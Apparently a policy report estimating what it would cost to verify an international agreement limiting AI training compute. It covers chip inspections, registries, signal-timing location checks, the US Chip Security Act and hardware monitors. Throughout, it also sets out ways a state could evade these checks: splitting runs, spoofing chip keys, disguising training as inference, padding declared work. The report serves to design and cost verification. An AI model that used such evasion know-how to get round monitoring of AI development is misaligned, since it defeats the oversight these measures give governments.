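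Electricity use provides a check on the number of data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, and that a data center typically draws about twice as much as its chips alone. The total is then roughly 20 gigawatts, enough for about 200 AI data centers if each drew 100 megawatts, or about 2,000 if each drew 10 megawatts (own arithmetic). A 10-megawatt site holds nearly 5,000 of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. Scher and Thiergart use a site with that many chips as an example of one that could join others in a secret run, so inspectors probably could not ignore sites of that size.

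A range of 200 to 2,000 sites therefore seems reasonable for early 2026, with 1,000 as a convenient middle value. The number of sites will probably rise. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for data centers of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of the year, though not all will serve AI and developers will abandon some.

The number of chips is probably growing faster than the number of sites, because the largest sites are getting much larger. The leading data centers had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A later table from Epoch AI projected 1.1 million at a single site, Colossus 2, for July 2026, and 3.7 million at a Meta site for the start of 2028. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's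 *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so an inspectorate could agree on one procedure with each company and use it at many sites.

### Visits cost more than chips

Baker's formula assumes that inspectors draw every chip independently from a single worldwide pool, which gives a small sample spread across many sites. If 20 million chips were distributed evenly over 1,000 sites, a sample of 4,600 would include four or five chips at the average site and at least one chip at about 990 of them (own arithmetic). Inspectors would therefore have to visit almost every data center in the world to check a few chips in each.

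Inspectors could save on travel by examining 23 chips at each of 200 randomly chosen sites, instead of spreading the same 4,600 checks across all 1,000 sites. But a cheater may keep all 10,000 chips of a secret run at one site. Inspectors would have a 20 percent chance of choosing that site, and examining more chips at other sites would not raise it. For a 90 percent chance, they would have to visit 900 sites (own arithmetic).

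Splitting the run across sites would not necessarily help the cheater. If a cheater used ten sites, inspectors who visited 200 at random would have an 89 percent chance of reaching at least one (own arithmetic), although they would have to examine more chips there to detect the cheating. The shift to smaller sites that MIRI expects would work well for evading inspectors who visit only large sites, but less well if they also choose small ones by lottery. Inspectors would also have to be free to return soon after a visit, since an operator that knew it would not be inspected again that year could begin cheating the next day.

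The formula also assumes that examining a chip always reveals its part in a violation. If half of the tampered chips passed the examination, inspectors would have to examine twice as many chips. Shavit's version allows for chips that have saved no fingerprint, but not for inspectors who overlook skilful tampering. Sampling based on either version cannot find chips missing from the registry.

### The cost in dollars

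The IAEA's verification programme spends an average of about $66,000 per field activity. The table shows annual costs in dollars, which we calculated by applying that average to three numbers of sites and three frequencies of visits.

| Data centers | One visit a year | Four visits a year | Twelve visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $13 million | $53 million | $158 million |
| 1,000 | $66 million | $264 million | $792 million |
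| 2,000 | $132 million | $528 million | $1.6 billion |

Quarterly visits to 1,000 sites would cost about a third more than the IAEA's verification programme costs now. The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because an extra visit costs much less than the average one. Going from four to twelve visits a year at 1,000 sites would add 8,000 trips. If each added only the roughly $7,000 that the IAEA spends on travel per visit, the total would rise to about $320 million (own arithmetic). But the extra trips would also need extra inspectors, so the true figure lies between $320 million and $792 million.

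A visit to a data center could cost more or less than a nuclear inspection. Inspectors would not need to take radioactive samples or send them to special laboratories. But finding tampering by a government's engineers requires rare skills and expensive instruments, and rival states might each insist on sending their own specialists. The IAEA's average cost may therefore be too low an estimate for visits where inspectors examine chips closely, and too high for visits where they only count them.

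Sending the sampled servers to a neutral central laboratory could reduce the cost of inspections. Examining a sample of 4,600 chips in the data centers would cost $264 million a year, or about $57,000 per chip, which is more than the price of a new one (own arithmetic). Almost all of that money would pay for getting inspectors into buildings. The laboratory would need to examine fewer than 20 chips per working day. Inspectors would still have to visit the buildings to look for unreported chips, but they could come less often.

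### What interruptions cost

An operator also loses income while its chips are out of use. The best available figures come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report that models the finances of a new 100-megawatt data center in the United States. In that model, a three-month delay in opening would cost the data center $178 million, a six-month delay $353 million, and a one-year delay $543 million, or more than 5 percent of its total value. These losses come to about $1.5 million to $2 million per day of delay (own arithmetic).

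The income a data center would have earned is a better guide to the cost of shutting it down for inspection than the cost of a late opening. A center that opens late still earns most of its income eventually, and its owner may not yet have paid for the chips, which usually arrive at the end of construction. An inspection would stop chips that the owner has already bought and that lose value every month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the income at nearly $200 million a month when the center first reaches full capacity, or about $6.6 million a day (own arithmetic). They caution that their model shows trends more reliably than exact amounts, and older chips earn less than the new ones it assumes. On this estimate, a day of shutdown may cost three or four times as much as a day of delay.

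At that rate, AI data centers drawing 20 gigawatts would earn at most about $480 billion a year. If inspections took 0.006 percent of their capacity out of use, as Baker estimates, the lost revenue would be about $30 million a year (own arithmetic), which is small compared with the cost of the visits.

The result depends on Baker's assumption that examining one chip idles only 100 chips. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so 100 is about right if inspectors switch off a single rack. But a large training run links thousands of chips that work in step, and all of them might have to wait if one rack were switched off. Shavit raises the same concern about the moment when a chip saves its fingerprint. Stopping a run on 100,000 Blackwell chips for one hour would cost about $550,000 in lost income (own arithmetic), more than eight times the average cost of an IAEA visit.

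Shutting down whole sites would be far more expensive. Stopping every AI data center in the world for one day would cost about $1.3 billion. Doing so at each quarterly visit would cost about $5.3 billion a year, 20 times as much as the visits themselves (own arithmetic). Nuclear plants shut down for their yearly inventories, which can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days at a large facility. Baker assumes that nuclear facilities lose an average of two days a year. The same loss at every AI data center would cost about $2.6 billion, or roughly 0.002 percent of world output (own arithmetic, with world output at about $115 trillion). That is the same share as in his nuclear estimate, so a loss of this size would have a precedent. But it would fall on a few large companies, which would have strong reasons to oppose it.

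Operators could avoid some of the loss by scheduling inspections during maintenance, but the advance notice would give a cheater time to hide evidence. Keeping spare racks to replace those being inspected would allow surprise visits. At about $3 million or more per 72-chip rack, one spare at each of 1,000 sites would cost at least $3 billion (own arithmetic), although owners could use the spares for less urgent work between visits.

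Baker's estimate of interruptions also leaves out chip factories. He assumed that inspectors could measure a factory's output without stopping production, for example by monitoring what goes into and comes out of its machines, and warned that the cost could otherwise be much higher.

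## Tracking chips and looking for unreported ones

Sampling at data centers cannot find unreported chips, so the inspectorate would also have to track new chips and search for hidden ones. The closest thing to an official cost figure for this work is $12 million over six years, which comes from a US bill against chip smuggling and excludes most of the expensive tasks.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

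A chip registry needs one entry when a factory finishes a chip and another each time the chip moves or changes hands. The first entry is simple for Nvidia's data-center chips. Each leaves production with a built-in digital certificate that lets software identify it, according to *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese business site CafeF.

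The later entries are harder to collect. Most Nvidia chips come from TSMC in Taiwan and may go through several rounds of testing, sometimes on more than one trip, before they reach a data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

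AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a case in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A registry that recorded only the first sale would have shown a buyer in India, and it would miss most smuggling of this kind.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed a registry backed by random inspections (CNAS 2023). CNAS (2025) recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, is re-exported or changes owner. A treaty registry could collect such a notice from both the seller and the buyer and compare the two.

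Scrapping is a weak point, because an owner can report a chip as destroyed and then sell it. Suppose owners retire two million chips a year in batches of 1,000. Sending an inspector to watch each batch being shredded would take 2,000 trips, or $132 million a year at the IAEA's average cost per field activity (own arithmetic). Having owners ship old chips to a few recycling plants with permanent inspectors would cost far less.

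The database should cost little. Ten million new chips a year with six entries each would produce 60 million records a year (own arithmetic), a routine volume for a bank or a parcel company. The main expense would be paying people to sort out entries that don't match.

### Locating a chip by timing a signal

Location verification, which means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, can catch some false entries without a visit. The most promising method measures how long a signal takes to travel. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip returns a reply signed with its own secret key, and the server records the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the distance:

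d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip. Dividing by two gives the one-way distance.

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and the landmark server is in Singapore. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends a message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds (own arithmetic). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the test can show that a chip is no farther away than it should be. A slow reply is inconclusive, because a congested network also causes delays.

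CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, puts the method's precision at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). For a single server to confirm that a chip is within 80 kilometres, the reply must return within 0.8 milliseconds (own arithmetic), so the server has to be nearby and the chip must reply almost instantly. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, claimed only that the method could identify the country a chip is in.

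Export control usually only requires knowing which country a chip is in. An AI agreement would need a more precise location, because a state could move chips from a declared site to a hidden one across town and the timing would hardly change. The method would help most with chips that cross borders, so inspectors would still have to visit buildings.

Checking a chip's location through a landmark server also works only when the chip has power and a network connection, so it reveals little during shipping and storage (Avellar 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Data centers that keep their machines off outside networks for security would need another arrangement. An owner with physical access might also extract a chip's secret key and use it in a device near the landmark server to reply in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*,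 propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead of by keys. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

### What the signals would cost

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only location-verification system for export control would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over 10 million chips, that is less than 10 cents each (own arithmetic).

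CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips timed signals and physical inspections would each find per dollar. Tavenner reports that physical inspections did not find more than timed signals in any scenario. The result is easy to believe, given what an average IAEA visit costs. CSET also assessed video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates based on a chip's network connections, and judged them all too insecure for now. It would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious readings.

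Investigating chips that fail to reply makes a $1 million system expensive. Suppose the system covers 10 million chips and one in 1,000 fails to reply in an average month for an innocent reason, such as a repair or a network fault. If those 10,000 chips fail in groups of ten, analysts have 1,000 cases to explain each month. At one working day per case, this would take about 55 people and cost $13 million a year at $240,000 each, the figure in the US estimate discussed below. If one case in 20 needed a visit, 600 visits a year would add $40 million (own arithmetic). The failure rate is a guess, and these costs are proportional to it.

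Landmark servers would probably cost more under a treaty too. Nvidia's system times signals against servers that Nvidia runs, and China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned the company about possible backdoors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. China would be very unlikely to accept compliance checks that rely on an American company's servers. Each side might run its own, or both might build and examine a shared set. Even at several times $1 million, the servers would cost much less than checking alerts.

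### The US estimate for the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to show that their products have not ended up in countries such as China. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, published its estimate for the act in May as *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

The office expects the bill to give BIS enough extra work for ten full-time employees. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify exporters without licences and write reports for Congress. Their pay and benefits would average $240,000 a year per employee.

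10 employees × $240,000 = $2.4 million a year

The office's total for fiscal years 2026 to 2031 is $12 million, which equals five full years at that yearly cost. Spending starts at $1 million in 2026, when little of the fiscal year remained, and reaches $3 million in 2031. The office expects few additional penalties, so income from fines would be negligible. The yearly cost is about 1.2 percent of what the IAEA's regular budget provides for verification (own arithmetic).

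US law also requires the office to say whether a bill imposes duties, called mandates, on private companies. It found one, which would require companies that don't need a licence but take part in making, selling or transferring the chips to give the Commerce Department information on request. The office expects them to have this information at hand, so the cost would stay below $214 million a year, the level at which the law treats a mandate as expensive. The expected cost could be a tiny fraction of that.

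### What the $12 million leaves out

The calculation leaves out the larger private cost. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need licences, which nobody has a right to receive, so US law does not treat a new licence condition as a mandate. If BIS made exporters install location software, pay auditors or keep staff to investigate chips that stop reporting, none of that spending would count towards the $214 million. The office therefore had no reason to estimate these compliance costs.

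The estimate also excludes foreign inspections. The bill would allow on-site audits as one way to show where chips are, but the ten employees' listed tasks do not include carrying them out. If half of the 1,000 AI data centers assumed earlier were outside the United States, visiting each once a year would cost $33 million at the IAEA's average, about 14 times the office's estimated yearly cost (own arithmetic).

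Keeping a registry is also missing from the list of tasks. In June, the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a version that would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. It would also let the department demand the necessary information from designers, sellers and transport companies (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Chips in the United States would be exempt from the whole scheme, but an AI agreement would have to cover them as well.

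BIS's workload has grown since May. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for many more shipments, including those to data centers anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also extends licensing to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS already had staffing shortages and licensing bottlenecks in April, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026).

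The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Avellar doubts that even this would give the agency enough resources for its duties. The request is more than twice the IAEA's regular verification budget, but it pays for controls on all goods with both civilian and military uses, so it isn't an estimate of what tracking chips would cost. Avellar suggests that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the checking. That would reduce the direct cost, but exporters would then pay, and society might save little.

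rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* claims that making exports conditional on security measures would need no additional government spending. The Congressional Budget Office's $12 million estimate is only modestly higher. Verifying an international agreement would cost governments much more, because inspectors could not rely on a seller's threat to withhold chips from a country that makes its own.

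The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence act, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the act, which it has done every year for half a century. A scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for smuggling, added to the pressure in November.

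If the act becomes law in late December with the June wording, the Commerce Department would have until about July 2027 to report on possible tracking methods and their costs. Final rules would be due by the end of that year (own arithmetic). Later reports would have to estimate the cost of defeating the methods on a large scale. Treaty negotiators would find that estimate particularly useful for judging how much protection each dollar buys.

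### What industry objects to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

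Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the objection. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, which can show where the chips are. Timed signals evidently work well enough for Nvidia to require them of customers, but they may not work against a government trying to falsify the results.

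Security is the more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that attackers who broke into a tracking system could locate chips in sensitive American facilities, or even disable them. It also expected tracking to add components, increase power use and slow processing, and thought foreign buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers. It was criticizing the bill as introduced in 2025, which also called for a study of ways to alter the functions of smuggled chips.

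CAIS Action Fund replies that the signals need only a software update, that the owner would control the software, and that it would not reveal what a chip computes. The June version of the bill partly addresses the critics' objections by ruling out any requirement for a remote off switch or hardware changes, and by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they would unduly harm American competitiveness. So the cost of new components is no longer a strong objection to this bill. The software could still have flaws, and someone would have to pay to maintain it for as long as the chips were in use.

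A chip's location alone may also reveal little about who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American cloud company or a Chinese firm behind a local front, and interpreting the data would require "vast infrastructure" and international cooperation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. Supporters want the data mainly for leads rather than proof. An inspectorate could do more with the same data than an export agency, because it would have access to buildings and ownership records that the agency lacks.

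The option of physical audits has a simpler flaw. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March calls them "periodic". Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this wording does not require random or short-notice visits. Surprise visits cost more to organise, so a treaty that copied the bill's wording might be cheaper to verify but much easier to cheat on.

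### How many chips may already be missing

A new registry would not include chips that had already disappeared. *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that the diversion found in recent court cases amounts to less than half of one percent. Both claims can be true because prosecutors find only some of the smuggling.

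Even the low estimate matters for an agreement, because that many chips could do one 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations at a time. The high estimate would be enough for nearly seven (own arithmetic). But the chips are probably scattered among many owners, and nobody could combine them quickly or secretly. China could also declare chips smuggled past American controls once an agreement began, if it had nothing to lose by admitting that it held them. An amnesty for chips it already held might therefore reduce the cost of searching more than any satellite would.

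### Where to look for undeclared sites

Searching a whole country for unreported data centers by satellite is expensive. At an assumed price of $20 per square kilometre for high-resolution images, a single pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $190 million. If analysts first used maps of power lines and industrial areas to narrow the search to 5 percent of the country, a pass would cost less than $10 million (own arithmetic). Even then, they would reliably find only the larger data centers. The 230 or so H100s needed for a run of 10²⁴ operations draw about a quarter of a megawatt (own arithmetic) and would fit in an ordinary office building.

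Electricity records could narrow the search at little cost, since utilities already know their large customers. A 10-megawatt data center running all year uses about 88 million kilowatt-hours (own arithmetic), and its demand hardly varies between day and night. But if the suspected state owns the utility, it can edit the records. It could also hide the data center inside a factory with its own large power supply. The inspectorate could compare the records with satellite measurements of heat, though that would again work best for large sites.

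Trade records can expose a smuggling route but would be a poor way to measure how many chips have moved along it. C4ADS, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from the US government, reports that it used them to identify a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan and had sent similar equipment to Beijing. In a later investigation, it found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that had moved through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. At $25,000 each, that would be about 540 chips, or 0.2 percent of Epoch AI's low estimate for smuggling into China (own arithmetic). C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, and some records lacked weights or insurance values.

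Internet scans cost even less. The security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips, including more than 1,100 gaming cards, whose monitoring software was open to anyone and whose network addresses appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that the addresses don't prove where the machines are, because traffic can pass through China on its way elsewhere. Owners can also block access to the software by changing a setting, as a government hiding a large training run presumably would.

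US authorities have hidden tracking devices in selected chip shipments, according to sources quoted by Reuters and cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). An international inspectorate could hardly track its members' shipments secretly, but it could ask them to accept seals and trackers on every shipment. These would also cover the period before a chip is connected and can reply to signals.

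### A rough price for the search

Epoch AI's work suggests that an outside research group can learn a good deal, largely from sales figures and other public information. But Epoch AI's total spending would be a poor guide to the cost of a search, because the group does much else and doesn't have to prove that a particular government is cheating. The CTBTO's data division, which has 103 people, is a better model for staffing. The table combines that number with the prices used above. The results are this report's own calculations, and the quantities are assumptions.

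| Task | Assumed amount | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts for images, power, trade and company records | 103 people at $240,000 | $25 million |
| Monthly images of known and suspected sites | 2,000 sites of 25 km² each, at $20 per km² | $12 million |
| Wider searches of likely areas | 500,000 km² twice a year, at $20 per km² | $20 million |
| Challenge inspections | 50 visits at $66,000 | $3 million |
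| Total | | $60 million |

This budget pays for an open-source search that would have a reasonable chance of detecting a large new data center but little chance of finding a few hundred chips in a basement. Challenge inspections could cost far more than shown, since a surprise visit to a military site might involve weeks of negotiation and a large team. Software that sorts images automatically could reduce the number of analysts needed.

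### Why the cost of intelligence is missing

Much of the search would fall to national intelligence agencies. BIS already uses intelligence to find diverted chips, along with trade data and tips from industry, but the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act includes nothing for intelligence work. Such estimates count only the change in spending that a bill would cause. If an agency moves ten analysts from another subject to chip smuggling, its budget stays the same and the estimate shows no cost, even though fewer analysts are left to cover the other subject.

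Secrecy is another reason, since a published price for monitoring one country's data centers would help that country work out how closely its rival was watching. Even an official with access to all the accounts would struggle to divide the cost of a satellite that photographs both missile bases and data centers. The search could look extremely expensive if the AI agreement were charged a full share of the satellite's cost, or almost free if it were charged only for the extra images.

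The answer matters most for countries without such satellites, which would have to rely on the inspectorate's open-source work or on tips from the United States and China. Both have reasons to be selective about what they pass on. An accused state could also reject evidence from an undisclosed source. The inspectorate would then have to confirm the tip with its own images or a challenge inspection, at its own expense.

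## Hardware that monitors how chips are used

Location checks and searches can show where chips are, but not what they compute. To be sure of that today, an inspectorate would have to read operators' code or make them switch the chips off. Engineers are developing equipment that could check, for example, whether a training run stayed below a threshold, while keeping everything else private. One design puts a monitoring processor and a sealed casing around the chips. Another records the traffic on the cables that enter and leave a data center. A third repeats a sample of operators' declared work on a separate cluster that all sides trust. Developing this equipment would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Using it could cost billions a year if it slowed the chips by even 1 percent.

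### A processor in a sealed casing

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes the most ambitious design. A small processor sits beside the AI chip, reads part of what the chip is doing and checks it against agreed rules. It then signs a certificate that the work complied, so the model and its data don't have to leave the building. A casing protects the processor and the connections it reads from.

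To enforce a compute threshold, these processors would have to count operations across thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Petrie and Aarne propose four steps.

1. The operator restarts every chip to clear its memory, and each monitoring processor opens a log with its own count at zero.
2. While the chip works, the processor adds the chip's operations to that count.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its whole log.
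4. The receiving processor adds any chips that are missing from its own log. For chips that are already there, it keeps the higher count.

The log has a separate entry for each chip, and the sum of the entries is the number of operations that could have contributed to the finished model. A single running total would count some operations twice, because chips send data back and forth. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000. For a million chips, the full log takes up only about 30 megabytes.

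An operator could still pass off the result of one run as ordinary data for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor certify large amounts of incoming data, or that the system accept only data that is at least some months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, an operator would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by chaining ten runs. Honest developers would face the delay too, unless they paid auditors to certify their newest data.

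The casing can be fairly simple if its only purpose is verification. It has to show an inspector that someone has opened it, and seals and cameras like those used for nuclear material might be enough. A casing that also disables the chip during a break-in needs sensors, a way of destroying the chip and probably a battery. This stronger version matters mainly when states want to prevent certain uses, not just detect them.

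The casing could surround one chip, a server, a rack or a whole building. A casing around a single chip has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Larger casings are quicker to design because they depend less on the details of the chip, but any repair inside means breaking the seal. To avoid this, operators could install spare chips and leave broken ones in place. Even one spare in a rack of 72 chips would add about 1.4 percent to the number of chips (own arithmetic), a noticeable expense.

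### Recording the traffic on the cables

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor the boundary of the data center rather than the chips. Passive splitters copy the light in every optical fiber that connects the cluster to the outside. A device then computes hashes of the copied data, which are short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. An auditor can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which checks it for compliance without publishing it.

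The design aims to make it infeasible to smuggle the results of a secret job out through the monitored cables. It includes a gateway to remove messages hidden in the timing of the traffic or in the technical headers of data packets. The design does not need a processor that both sides trust, which is a considerable advantage between rivals. But it records only what enters and leaves, so inspectors still need a way to check what happened in between.

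The operator would also have to keep the data in case an auditor asked for it. At an average of 10 gigabits a second, a site would accumulate about 9.7 petabytes in 90 days. Storing that would cost about $200,000 at an assumed $20 per terabyte (own arithmetic). Text takes up very little space, so many sites would need less storage, but a site that served video could need much more.

Power meters are a simpler kind of external device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to use them. An inspector reads the code of an approved job once while recording the job's power draw and network activity. After that, the inspectorate only compares new readings with that pattern and asks to see the code again if they differ. Without the initial look at the code, the readings would be easy to fake. A state could disguise training as inference by accepting a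 slowdown of perhaps 20 percent, and Scher and Thiergart assume that a determined government would spend billions of dollars on evasion. They want verification to make a forbidden run at least 100 times slower, so a disguise that slows it by only about 20 percent is a serious weakness.

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

The trusted cluster would rely on records that operators keep of each job. For a training run, these include the code, data, settings and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). Inspectors choose a segment of the run between two checkpoints. The cluster repeats the work from the first checkpoint, compares its result with the second, and reports only whether they match. If enough of a data center's chip time passes this test, the unexplained time is too short to hide a forbidden run.

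Inspectors can calculate how much work the cluster has to repeat in the same way as they calculate how many chips to sample. If the record is false for a small share x of the declared chip time, they have to re-run about 2.3 / x randomly chosen segments for a 90 percent chance of finding one that was falsely recorded.

A run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days would need 2,300 H100s. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that is 2.3 percent of the chip time, and inspectors would need to re-run about 100 segments. If they sampled from all 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, the run's share would be only 0.0115 percent, and they would need to re-run about 20,000 segments. If each segment is ten minutes of work by 100 chips, re-running 20,000 of them within 100 days would take about 140 chips running continuously and would repeat less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the world's AI computing (own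 arithmetic). For a limit of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would need about 1,400 chips.

These low numbers depend on inspectors being able to check one group of chips at a time. In a large training run, each group constantly receives data from the others, and the operator would have to record that data too. If inspectors instead had to repeat ten minutes of an entire run on 100,000 chips, the 140-chip cluster would need about five days (own arithmetic).

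Checkpoints are another expense. A 100-day run contains 14,400 ten-minute segments, and storing a 10-terabyte checkpoint for each would cost about $2.9 million at $20 per terabyte. Saving once an hour would reduce that to about $500,000, but inspectors would then have to repeat an hour of work for each check and would need a cluster six times as large (own arithmetic, with assumed sizes and prices).

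A correct result also doesn't prove that the job needed all the time the operator claimed for it. Chips often calculate something twice to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations that really takes 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could exaggerate such waste. If a fifth of the declared time at a site with 100,000 H100s were padding, the equivalent of 20,000 chips would be free for secret work, enough for a run of nearly 10²⁶ operations in 100 days (own arithmetic). The trusted cluster would therefore have to measure how long each segment takes on the same type of chip. This would require chips of every major type, and buying new types as they appeared.

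### What development would cost

The processor and casing need the most development. In a 2025 essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), Ammann and Dalrymple propose a publicly backed program costing around $30 million over three years. It would work in the open so that outsiders could examine the design. The money would pay for a mature prototype that works in a realistic setting. Chip designers and cloud companies would then adapt the prototype for production, so the $30 million excludes the cost of finishing, manufacturing and installing the product.

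Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a working version compatible with leading chips at $10 million to $100 million. They also estimate how much labour each part would need.

| Part of the work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident casing | 2–10 |
| Study of existing network cards that could house the processor | 2–4 |
| Open design for a new monitoring processor | 10–40 |
| Language for recording what chips do, with checks that the record is true | about 20 |
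| Tools that translate chip instructions into that language | about 4 |
| Automatic checks of basic rules | 4 |
| Automatic checks of more complicated rules | 10 or more |
| Total (own arithmetic) | 52–92 or more |

The labour would cost between $12 million and $22 million (own arithmetic) at $240,000 per person-year, the Congressional Budget Office's figure for US export-control staff. Chip designers may well earn more. The total also leaves out the cost of combining the parts, making test chips and hiring specialists to try to break the system.

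Test hardware could cost as much as the labour. In its 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP estimates that a single advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions. A $30 million program that bought a $20 million cluster probably couldn't pay for even the lowest estimate of labour. IFP proposes that AI companies and cloud providers contribute the hardware. It also wants government and industry to build a pilot data center with all the verification equipment, because testing the parts separately won't show whether they work together at an acceptable cost.

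A device that records traffic looks much cheaper to develop. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively little for parts. Five engineers for four months would cost $400,000 at the same rate (own arithmetic). A version that rival governments would accept would cost considerably more, because each government would want its own experts to take it apart.

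Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that the world had spent less than £15 million, and possibly only £5 million to £10 million, on technical research into AI verification for international agreements. His essay, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, urges the British government to invest in the field. Milton runs Amodo Design, a Sheffield company that sells this kind of work, and he admits to "talking our own book". His company would benefit if governments thought the field was neglected, but the low figure is plausible given how few projects exist.

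Milton also counts only about 15 full-time engineers in the field worldwide. IFP says barely 50 people work on technical AI verification, and calls even that count optimistic. Both figures could be right if most of the 50 are researchers or work part-time. Fifteen engineers working only on the tasks in the table would need three and a half to six years (own arithmetic). A larger budget would not immediately shorten this, because people with experience in both chip security and AI would be hard to find.

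Philanthropy has provided some of the money. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, offered between $2 million and $10 million in total for prototypes, casings and attempts to break them. Ten million dollars would be a large addition to the £15 million the world had spent on the field, but it would pay for only about 40 person-years at $240,000 each (own arithmetic).

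### What installation would cost

Petrie and Aarne set cost targets for the processor and casing instead of estimating a price. They roughly guess that AI developers might tolerate cost increases of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with high-level support. On a $25,000 chip, these increases would be $250 to $500, $1,250 and $5,000 (own arithmetic). The actual equipment could cost more or less.

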